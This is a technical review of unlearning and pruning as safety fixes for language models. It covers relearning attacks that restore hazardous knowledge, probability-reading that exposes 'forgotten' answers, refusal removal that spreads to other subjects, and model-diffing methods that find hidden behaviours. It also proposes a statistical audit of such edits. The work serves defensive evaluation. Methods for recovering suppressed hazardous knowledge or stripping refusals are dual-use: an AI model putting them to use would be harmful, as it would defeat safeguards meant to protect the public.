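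The experiments support the remedy better than the theory does. Dang and colleagues describe the remedy as theoretically guaranteed, but by their formula the noise has at most a one-half probability of cancelling a term's effect. They also acknowledge that the noise doesn't erase the hazardous knowledge.

### Refusal can disappear in other subjects

A developer may want a model to stop refusing requests in one area. A security company, for example, might want help testing its own systems. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals on one subject and used NPO to unlearn them.

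With cybersecurity as the subject, Mistral-7B's refusal rate there fell from 67% to 6%, but its refusals of general safety prompts also fell, from 94% to 64%. Unlearning refusals of the safety prompts themselves did more damage. The third and sixth columns show the results when the researchers added retain data from the affected subjects:

| Refusal rate (%) | Mistral, original | Mistral, unlearned | Mistral, with retain data | Qwen, original | Qwen, unlearned | Qwen, with retain data |
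|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |

Retain data restored all of the cybersecurity refusals Mistral had lost, but only about 30% of its lost bias refusals. In Qwen, it restored about half of the lost cybersecurity refusals and none of the lost privacy refusals. It also brought back a little of the over-refusal that unlearning had removed.

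MMLU scores barely reflected any of this, falling from 59.1% to 58.0% in Mistral and from 71.7% to 71.5% in Qwen. They were stable partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions whose MMLU accuracy had dropped by less than 3% on a set of five subjects.

Some of the spread was predictable, since "safety" is a broad category that could reasonably include a prompt about hacking. Before unlearning, Mistral's internal direction for safety prompts overlapped with those for all the other subjects, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. The damage followed roughly the same pattern. A developer could use such overlaps to decide which refusals to test first, but two interventions are too few to show how well overlap predicts damage.

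The term "emergent misalignment" in the title overstates these results. Models refused less often in other subjects, but the measurements don't show that the models began giving harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it.

### Suppressed words and misleading confidence

A model that has forgotten that a particular man is a carpenter should still write "carpenter" in an article about furniture. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* by measuring the probabilities of forget-set words in unrelated Wikipedia text. They compared a model unlearned with NPO to a copy fine-tuned only on the retain set. NPO lowered the probabilities by 0.12 on average, and many fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

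Lowering an answer's probability too far can also reveal the answer. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 questions from the forget set into multiple-choice questions and looked at the option to which the NPO model gave the lowest probability. When that probability was very low, the option was often the right answer. A model that had never learned the answer would not single it out in this way, so anyone who can read the probabilities could use them to recover supposedly forgotten facts. The model is also badly miscalibrated on these questions, because it gives the correct option a probability close to zero.

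Scholten and colleagues' alternative, partial model collapse, avoids training against the true answer. The model writes several answers to each forget-set question, then trains on one chosen by a scoring rule that gives higher scores to answers less like its original one. Repeating this makes the original answer disappear. The method left the average probability of forget-set words in the Wikipedia text unchanged, and the right answer no longer stood out as the least likely option. However, some of the replacement answers were gibberish or invented facts. The researchers left relearning for future work.

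Confidence matters in judging whether a model has forgotten something at all. Wei and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of "yes", "no" or "unknown". A model that gives 100% to one answer has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its probability equally between two has an entropy of 1. A fact counted as known if the model answered "yes" with an entropy of no more than 1. A stricter limit made unlearning look more successful, because it excluded facts that the model confirmed with less certainty but that still helped a judge infer the target.

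They used temperature scaling to make these probabilities more reliable, but didn't measure whether unlearning damaged calibration. If it did, reusing a temperature fitted before unlearning could make a change in calibration look like a change in knowledge.

### Why collateral damage might predict relearning

Sondej and Yang linked the damage unlearning causes to how long the forgetting lasts. They unlearned hazardous facts in Llama-3.1-8B, trained the model on different facts from the same field, and tested whether it recovered the original ones. The new training data didn't include the tested facts, so any recovery had to come from what remained in the model.

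They did this for 50 unlearning runs and divided each at the moment when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting that happened before that moment survived the new training, but later forgetting was usually reversible. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% before the retain loss has risen by 0.1%, and then to 30%. The new training might bring it back to 45%, but not to 60%.

The capital-city example suggests why. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, or by damaging the model's general notion of a capital. Damage to the general notion also affects Madrid, so it raises the retain loss. But this damage is easy to repair, because training on any text about capitals restores the notion, and "Paris" returns along with the other capitals. Text about Spain does much less to restore the specific link between France and Paris.

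If this is right, collateral damage is both harmful in itself and a sign that the fix may not last. The exact threshold is less convincing. A 0.1% rise would increase a loss of 2 to only 2.002, and Sondej and Yang found the figure by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held. The weights have also changed more in total by the later parts of a run, which could make unlearning in those parts less durable for other reasons.

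The unlearning method CIR is designed to preserve shared concepts. The update to a weight matrix is the product of the activations entering it and the gradients coming back from its output. CIR finds the directions that vary most across the forget-set text, which tend to represent general content. Before computing the update, it removes 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

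On the biology questions, CIR lowered accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the best older method did, even though the older methods were allowed 30 times more disruption. The ratio is this large mostly because the older methods did so badly. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before reaching chance, so the best older method must have lowered it by less than one point after retraining.

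### Does the link hold up?

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation for relearning. They estimated each neuron's effect on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Neurons that had supported the answer mostly still did so after unlearning. The larger change was in other neurons, which began to suppress the answer. Further training can disrupt this suppression and expose the remaining knowledge.

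Their results allow a rough test of the link. After unlearning, all seven methods they compared had reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0%. The researchers then retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested the rest:

| Method | Llama: retain-set score (%) | Llama: forgotten facts recovered (%) | Qwen: retain-set score (%) | Qwen: forgotten facts recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
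| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 68.4 | 36.2 | 52.6 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 48.1 | 62.1 | 27.8 |
| DPO | 81.5 | 31.6 | 60.8 | 47.6 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 72.6 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 42.1 |
| KLUE | 81.7 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 33.3 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 75.9 | 4.8 |

SSIUU, the paper's own method, penalises the growth of suppressing neurons. It did the least damage in both models and resisted recovery best, while gradient ascent did worst on both measures. The pattern is weaker among the methods in between. The rank correlation between doing less damage and resisting recovery is 0.86 for Qwen but only 0.43 for Llama, where NPO did more damage than most methods and still resisted recovery well.

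A newer study, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), controlled the damage by stopping every method once the KL divergence on general text passed 0.01. In a test of unlearning a tendency to give abusive advice about animals, several older methods removed as much of the tendency as RepSelect did within that limit. Retraining then fully reversed the older methods' unlearning, while much of RepSelect's survived. Low disruption is therefore not enough to make a fix last. However, the limit may have been looser than the earlier 0.1% threshold. If the loss on that text is about 2, a rise of 0.01 would be 0.5%.

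The difference came from where each method changed the model. Sondej and colleagues looked at the 50 most prominent directions in the model's response to forget-set text, which also accounted for 36% of the variation in its response to ordinary text. Of the changes they analysed, 33% to 41% of those made by older methods fell in these directions, as did 34% of those made by simulated retraining. Only about 6% of RepSelect's changes did, so retraining left them mostly intact.

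Pruning provides the strongest counterexample to a simple link between damage and relearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, extended the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots. Their method, forget-retain pruning, scores individual weights instead of whole neurons and zeroes large ones whose inputs are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. They then retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ordinary retain data:

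| Method | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after retraining (%) | MMLU, before → after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 → 58.1 | 78.8 → 79.2 |
| RMU | 47.9 → 55.2 | 78.2 → 79.1 |
| Selective pruning | 51.5 → 51.3 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 42.9 → 41.7 | 66.8 → 70.7 |

RMU barely affected MMLU scores, but retraining reversed about 70% of its forgetting. Forget-retain pruning lowered MMLU scores by 12 points, and its forgetting persisted after retraining. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation entering it, so retraining can hardly change a weight whose input stays near zero on the new text, whether or not the rest of the model is damaged.

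This also begins to answer whether pruning removes an ability or hides it, a question Pochinkov and Schoots left open. The effect of selective pruning lasted through this retraining, but it was only seven points to begin with. Retraining on a mixture of forgotten and ordinary text undid more of the unlearning. In a 3-billion-weight model that had unlearned TOFU facts, a score for how much of the forgotten text the model could reproduce rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with selective pruning, from 0.07 to 0.15 with forget-retain pruning, and from 0.05 to 0.76 with RMU. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models also recovered after training on a few harmful examples.

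The 0.1% threshold therefore looks too specific to be a general rule. The evidence better supports the claim that changes to features shared with ordinary text are both damaging and easy to reverse. A developer can't tell from the retain loss whether unlearning will last and has to test it with further training.

The result of a relearning test can depend on the training data. Fan and colleagues found that NPO generally resisted retraining on the forget set better than RMU did, but it was less resistant to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, as measured by WMDP accuracy. A test that retrains only on hazardous text may therefore mislead about how well unlearning survives ordinary fine-tuning.

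Resistance to relearning can itself be a side effect. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) points out that a model may recover little of what it forgot because it has become worse at learning anything new. The paper tests unlearned models on new tasks as well as forgotten ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found a similar rigidity in conversation. In some self-correction tests, models almost stopped changing their answers as unlearning became stronger. This helps keep forgotten facts from resurfacing, but it also makes a model less useful to someone who corrects a mistake.

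### The best case for unlearning

Some recent methods cause much less damage than gradient ascent. CALIBURN works token by token and pushes hardest on tokens that the model still predicts confidently. If p is the probability of an unwanted token, its forget loss is:

−log(1 − σ(β log(p / (1 − p))))

During training, CALIBURN treats the 1 − p in the denominator as a constant, so its update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by βp^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β). With β = 2, a token the model gives 90% probability gets 81 times the weight of one it gives 10%, so tokens the model has already forgotten contribute little to the update. The paper calls this "self-calibrated", but it is unrelated to confidence calibration.

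The best results are for the Harry Potter books. Using only 132 short questions and answers, CALIBURN cut Llama-3.2-3B's score for knowledge of the books from 40.0 to 0.7, while MMLU fell from 60.5% to 59.1%. In a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the knowledge score fell to zero and MMLU dropped by 0.12 points.

Hazardous biology was harder. Without retain data, CALIBURN reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 28.4%, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 51.4%. RMU with retain data reduced biology accuracy to 31.9% and MMLU accuracy by less than one point. CALIBURN's advantage is therefore clearest when a developer has no suitable retain set. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested its robustness with a role-play prompt designed to extract the forgotten knowledge, but this test gives little evidence about relearning.

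RepSelect provides stronger evidence of lasting removal. Across three models and five forget sets, the probability of unwanted answers after retraining fell 4 to 40 times as much as with the best older method. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original, and an attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who didn't. The method also worked on sycophancy and abusive advice, which are harder to isolate than facts because the features behind them appear in many kinds of text.

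Even the best methods don't rule out recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that retraining could restore some knowledge after CIR, and that combining CIR with a second technique substantially reduced the recovery. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the methods it reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, though most safety fixes don't need to meet that standard.

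## Comparing a model with its edited copy to find unexpected damage

Orgad and colleagues guessed where to look for damage, and so discovered that their pruned Llama refused harmless financial questions. A developer can also search for damage without guessing where it is, by giving the original model and the edited copy the same inputs and looking for differences. The developer can compare the models' outputs or, with more resources, their internal vectors.

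### Equal accuracy, different answers

An answer flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, counted flips between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school maths problems. The copies came from two methods of quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. These are the averages over five versions of each copy:

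| | Copy B right (%) | Copy B wrong (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A right | 65.16 | 9.12 | 74.28 |
| Copy A wrong | 8.54 | 17.18 | 25.72 |
| Total | 73.70 | 26.30 | 100 |

The two accuracies differ by only 0.58 points, but on 17.66% of the problems one copy was right and the other was wrong.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" for compressed language models. They mostly studied quantization but also pruned Llama 2 13B. As they dropped more of its last layers, or deleted more weights with Wanda, flips increased steadily while MMLU accuracy barely changed.

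A damaged model gains nearly as many right answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B, the gap on MMLU averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

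If a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, those rates mean it loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 change to the right option, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues note that more than a third usually change to the right option, which brings the gains and losses even closer.

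Flips are common even when accuracy doesn't change. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a quantized model and its original. Accuracy was identical in 145, and 128 of those still had flips. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the quantized model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. Song and Zheng saw similar flips after removing experts.

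A high flip count is only a warning, since some flips are improvements. Reading the questions that went from right to wrong is useful because it can show what they have in common. If the failures were concentrated in one small subject, such as tax law, they would all appear in that list.

A developer should give both models the same questions and score their answers the same way. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's measured accuracy on school maths rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the models choose their words partly at random, the original's answers will also differ from one run to the next, so the developer should first measure how often that happens.

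### Which inputs change

Deleting parts of a model is more likely to change its output on some inputs than on others. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) looked for examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. They used BERT and BiLSTM, two kinds of language model that are older and much smaller than today's, and trained each version 30 times. They counted an example as a disagreement if the pruned versions' most common prediction differed from the unpruned versions' most common prediction.

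On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the least damaging pruning method changed BERT's predictions on 3% of the examples after removing 20% of its weights, 8% after removing 70%, and 28% after removing 99%. Across the four datasets, the examples on which the original and pruned models disagreed tended to be longer and contain more difficult words.

Pruning also reduced accuracy much more on these examples than on the full datasets. This partly follows from how the examples were selected, because when two models choose different labels, at most one can be right. The finding about length and difficulty is more useful to a developer because it suggests that testing only short, simple prompts will miss some of the damage.

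### KL divergence on neutral text

Counting flips requires questions with known answers, but KL divergence can be measured on any text. The developer runs both models on the same passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and compares their probabilities for each next token. If p is the original model's probability for token v at position t, and q is the edited copy's, then over T positions:

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

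The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Neither model has to write anything, so the measurement is fast.

However, an average can hide a rare but serious change. Suppose one edited copy matches the original at 9,999 of 10,000 tokens. At the other token, the original gives "micrograms" a 99% probability and "milligrams" 1%, and the copy reverses them, so it recommends a thousandfold overdose. The divergence at that token is about 4.5, but the average is only 0.00045. A second copy lowers the most likely token from 60% to 55% everywhere and raises the only alternative from 40% to 45%. Its average is 0.005, 11 times that of the copy that recommends the overdose, even though its first choice never changes. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) makes the same criticism of KL divergence in a study of compressing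 a model's working memory.

Neutral text also contains few requests that a model might refuse, so an edited copy that won't discuss retirement savings may still predict an encyclopedia article about pensions well.

KL divergence also measures how large a change is, but not whether it makes the model worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 altered copies of 19 models, including pruned copies and copies with layers removed. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same divergence from the original on school maths problems and changed its preferred token about equally often. The copy pruned by removing the smallest weights was 33.3 points less accurate than the original, while the copy pruned with Wanda was 4.8 points more accurate.

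Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same weakness in 69 quantized copies of two models. Across all copies of each model, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. These groups had only 16 or 17 copies each, so a weak relationship is still possible. Using the 99th percentile of the token divergences instead of the average didn't help. A safety fix that deletes very few weights will often produce a model in this near-original range, where KL divergence is least informative about quality.

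Low divergence is still some evidence that a model has kept its overall accuracy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization* added noise to six models, and all of them kept their benchmark accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

In those tests, reported in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), larger divergences affected maths and coding scores more than they affected the ability to retrieve facts from a long text.

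KL divergence values are comparable only for the same model on the same text. Felicio looked at pairs of copies that changed the preferred token at clearly different rates. Ranking by KL divergence put 0.2% of the pairs in the wrong order when the model and text were the same, but 10.8% when they could differ. The number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halves the changes.

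Software can also introduce errors. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the average divergence of two near-identical copies by 19.0% and 4.4%. It gave negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. KL divergence can't be negative, so a developer who sees a negative value at any token should distrust the average.

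### Descriptions of what changed

Flip counts and KL divergence measure how much a model's outputs change, but they don't describe the change in words. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated that description in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a testable statement, such as "gives shorter answers". A language model then checked the statements on 500 new prompts.

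One test compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice, even though it was relevant to only 3.4% of the new prompts. It also found that the copy's answers were much shorter, and a count confirmed this, with an average of 68 tokens for the copy and 496 for the original.

The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in the model's answers. It did find that this model made more factual errors, a side effect of the training. A variant that used KL divergence to locate disagreements found mostly formatting differences.

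Kempf and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, but the method needs only the models' answers, so it should also work on pruned ones. The choice of prompts matters most. If ten of the 1,000 prompts had asked for harmless financial advice, Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama would have refused about seven of them.

### How MNEME compares internal features

Comparing internal vectors might reveal changes that rarely show in a model's answers. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, describe a method that works in five steps:

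1. They run the original and the edited model on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat logs and record both models' vectors at layer 14. The text doesn't have to be related to the edit.
2. They train a crosscoder, a network that represents each pair of vectors using about 100 features from a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000. Each feature has one direction for each model, and adding up the active features should reproduce both vectors.
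3. They measure each feature's strength in each model, a step called latent scaling. They leave the feature out of the reproduced vector ĥ and find the number β that minimises ‖h − ĥ − βd‖², where h is the real vector and d is the feature's direction. If β is 0.9 in the original and 0.2 in the edited model, the edit has suppressed the feature.
4. A language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a description of it.
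5. A language model shortens the description to a subject, such as "religion".

Kassem and colleagues first tested MNEME on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU. They checked whether the subjects it flagged matched the MMLU subjects that unlearning had affected. They also tested a coding model that showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. Recall is the share of the real effects that the method found:

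| Test | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3B | 96 | not reported |
| Unlearning, Zephyr 7B | 98 | not reported |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | 92 | not reported |
| Emergent misalignment, damaged subjects | 92.2 | 63.0 |
| Emergent misalignment, harmful behaviours | 68.2 | 68.2 |

The unlearning scores are hard to interpret without recall. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if unlearning had damaged five of them, a method that flagged nothing would be 91% accurate. In the fourth row, MNEME was 92.2% accurate but missed more than a third of the damaged subjects.

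In the last row, accuracy equals recall and the paper reports no false alarms. Both can be true only if every test case was harmful, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often MNEME would raise a false alarm.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a best accuracy of 95%, but the unlearning results reach 98%. Accuracy on emergent misalignment is 50% in the introduction but 68.2% in the results table. For harmless-looking fine-tuning, it is 85% in the introduction, but 82.2% and 92.9% for two datasets in the results. On the second dataset, simply asking GPT-4o to guess the side effects did slightly better, at 94.1%. According to the abstract, retraining can partly reverse the side effects, but the paper describes no such experiment.

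The unlearning results also don't test the whole method, because Kassem and colleagues replaced latent scaling with a simpler comparison of the lengths of each feature's two directions. A developer could find damaged MMLU subjects far more easily by running MMLU and looking at each subject's score. MNEME would be most valuable for damage that no benchmark covers, but these results give little evidence that it can find such damage.

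### Internal comparisons of pruned models

Kassem and colleagues didn't test MNEME on pruned or ablated models. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared the features of pruned models with those of the originals. They used three models with 1 to 2 billion weights and trained a separate dictionary for each version. After deleting 30% of the weights with Wanda, they could match 67% of the original features in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. Rarely active features survived more often than frequently active ones.

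These survival rates may not reflect the effects of pruning alone. Two dictionaries trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues seem to have used the same starting point for the original and pruned models' dictionaries, which could explain much of the higher match. It could also explain why rare features survived, because training adjusts them less often and may leave them closer to where they started.

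Features that survived pruning were no more important to the model's output than features that were lost. When the researchers switched off single features of each kind, the average effects differed by at most 1.2%. A developer therefore can't use feature survival to judge whether a pruned model still works.

A dictionary made for the original model can also score well on a badly damaged copy. Deleting half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000. The original model's dictionary still accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the pruned model's internal vectors, compared with 98.9% before pruning.

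A newer crosscoder design might be better at detecting what a deletion removed. Standard crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, which can hide something that exists in only one of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model, so an ability lost to pruning could show up among the original model's reserved features. This still needs to be tested on pruned models.

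### What each comparison costs

A developer who already runs benchmarks on both models can count flips with almost no extra work, since it only requires saving the individual answers. After every edit, it is worth counting the flips and reading the answers that got worse.

Computing KL divergence takes one pass of each model over the text, but storing the probabilities can be a problem. Nikolić and colleagues calculate that a full set for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens takes about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million positions. Keeping only the 60 most likely tokens at each position reduces this to less than half a gigabyte. KL divergence is most useful for screening many versions of the same fix and discarding the clearly damaged ones. When both models are available, Felicio recommends counting changed token choices, which requires no more resources.

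In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the two models write up to about 2 million tokens in total, and a language model then compares their answers. That is a reasonable amount of computation to do before releasing an edited model to the public, especially if the prompts resemble what its users will ask.

MNEME is much more expensive. Both models have to process 200 million tokens, and for Llama 2 7B the crosscoder alone has about 2.1 billion weights to train. Another model then has to describe the features. For most deletion fixes, the money would be better spent on testing more prompts and reading the answers more closely. MNEME makes more sense when a developer suspects a hidden change, like the Gemma model's assumption about its users, and can follow up each flagged feature by testing the model's behaviour directly.

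## What a minimal side-effect audit should cover

The failures described so far suggest nine checks to run on a model after part of it is deleted. They are a proposal, not an existing standard. The numbers in the pass rules are starting points, which developers should adjust to the harm a mistake could do. They must do this before testing, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a limit that the model passes.

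### Existing tests for activation steering

The closest existing test suites are for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal vectors while it runs. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used 18 datasets to measure side effects in nine areas, including bias, hallucination and moral judgement. Two of the five methods it tested are close to component deletion because they use directional ablation, which removes a direction from the internal vectors instead of adding one.

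Their overall measure of side effects is:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If a model gains 10 points on one dataset and loses 10 on another, its entanglement is 10, while a plain average of the changes would be 0. The measure doesn't distinguish gains from losses, so a developer still has to look at each dataset.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, with scores up to 76% worse, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. The reasoning result comes mainly from multiple-choice tests, where scores often hold steady even when long reasoning fails, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The suite's nine areas don't cover confidence calibration, over-refusal or relearning, so it can supply only part of an audit.

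In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models, one at a time, and had another language model score every answer on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. If deletion has similarly broad effects, a developer who checks only five benchmarks will miss most of them.

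Their results are also evidence against skipping a test just because two behaviours look unrelated inside the model. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal. The rough match Mushtaq and colleagues found between internal overlap and lost refusals therefore seems a less dependable guide.

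### Telling a real loss from chance

The original and edited models should answer the same questions, so that differences between questions don't obscure differences between models. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls a question a "fix" if only the new version gets it right and a "break" if only the old version does. With f fixes and b breaks among N questions:

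change in accuracy = (f − b) / N

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the fixes and breaks. If an edit has no overall effect, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a break. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which two models score 99.7% and 99.6% on the same 10,000 cases. If the better model alone is right on 11 cases and the worse model alone is right on 1, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 0.6% of the time. If the numbers are 25 and 15, the accuracies are still 99.7% and 99.6%, but the probability is 15%.

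*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test that looks only for losses.

The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and δ the net loss worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that loss (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level:

N ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

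If 5% of answers change, detecting a one-point loss in accuracy takes about 3,900 paired questions, and detecting a two-point loss takes about 1,000. Without pairing, detecting a one-point loss from 70% accuracy would take about 33,000 questions for each model. An audit needs more questions when more answers change. In Singh's comparison of two quantized copies, 17.66% of answers changed, and at that rate detecting a one-point loss takes about 13,900 paired questions.

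A result that isn't statistically significant shouldn't count as a pass. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, the edited model misses 30 questions the original got right and gets 20 right that the original missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.20, so the one-point loss could be chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4, so the true loss could be more than two points. With a small enough test, even a badly damaged model will show no significant loss.

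A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The developer chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, and passes the model only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With an observed loss of L = (b − f)/N, the rule is:

L + 1.96 × √((d − L²) / N) < margin

The edit in the example fails a two-point margin because the upper limit on its loss is 2.4 points. If the same rates held over 4,000 questions, the upper limit would be 1.7 and the edit would pass. McNemar's test would also show that the one-point loss was almost certainly real (p ≈ 0.005). The developer accepted a loss of that size by choosing a two-point margin, and that choice is a judgment about the consequences of more wrong answers. For a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, each point lost means 1,000 more wrong answers daily.

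If an edit changes 5% of answers without lowering the model's true score, showing that any loss is within a one-point margin takes about 3,900 questions. If the edit lowers the true score by half a point, it takes about 15,700. The margin should therefore be well above the loss the developer expects.

Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that passes all 300 could still have a failure rate near 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide much less information than one answer to each of 300 different prompts.

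The more tests an audit includes, the more likely a harmless edit is to fail at least one. If the edit has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Doubling the number of questions to about 8,000 raises the chance of passing each test to 98% and the chance of passing all ten to 82%. A developer who can't run that many questions should widen the margins before testing instead of excusing failures afterwards.

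### A record of the deletion, and proof that it is active

"Zeroing 12 heads" can describe several procedures, and the choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a study's conclusion. The record should therefore include:

- the exact model file and the software version
- every deleted component, its replacement value and the token positions affected
- the scoring data and the retain set
- the settings that determined how much to delete

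It passes if a second person can use it to rebuild the same edited model.

Even a perfect record doesn't prove that users are getting the edited model. Yin and colleagues note that run-time ablation needs special software, and an update to that software could drop the ablation without any error message. An engineer could also compress the original file by mistake and put that copy on the server.

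For a permanent deletion, the developer can compare the file on the server with the tested file and confirm that the listed weights are zero. For a run-time ablation, the developer can send the live service 50 fixed prompts on which the original and edited models clearly differ, then compare its token probabilities with those of the tested copy. The check passes if they match on every prompt, apart from the small differences between repeated runs.

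### The target behaviour

Orgad and colleagues' pruning worked much better on requests similar to the scoring data than on others, so the test requests should come from a different source. The developer should try each request on its own, with several jailbreaks, and with refusal disabled, which helps distinguish a lost ability from extra refusals. Each response should be labeled as harmful, a refusal, harmless help or incoherent. Incoherent text needs its own count because methods for scoring responses treat it differently.

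For plain requests, a reasonable pass rule is no harmful answers in 300 requests. Passing is still a weak guarantee against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

The same rule would be unrealistic for the strongest attacks, which still drew harmful answers from Orgad and colleagues' pruned models. The developer should set a required reduction in harmful answers for each attack in advance and report the results separately. A fix that passes on plain requests but fails under attack may still be useful against casual misuse, but nobody should describe it as protection against determined attackers.

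### Harmless requests near the target

Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama refused ordinary financial questions, so an audit should test subjects close to the target. Before the edit, the developer lists subjects that share words, facts or skills with the target. For malware, these might include ordinary programming, setting up antivirus software and explaining why an email looks like a scam. Some prompts should be long, and some should be in the other languages users write in, because a retain set often lacks both.

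Each subject needs its own pass rule, based on the share of prompts that get a full, correct answer, because an average across subjects can hide a complete failure in one. If 5% of answers change, a five-point margin requires roughly 160 prompts per subject, and a two-point margin requires about 1,000.

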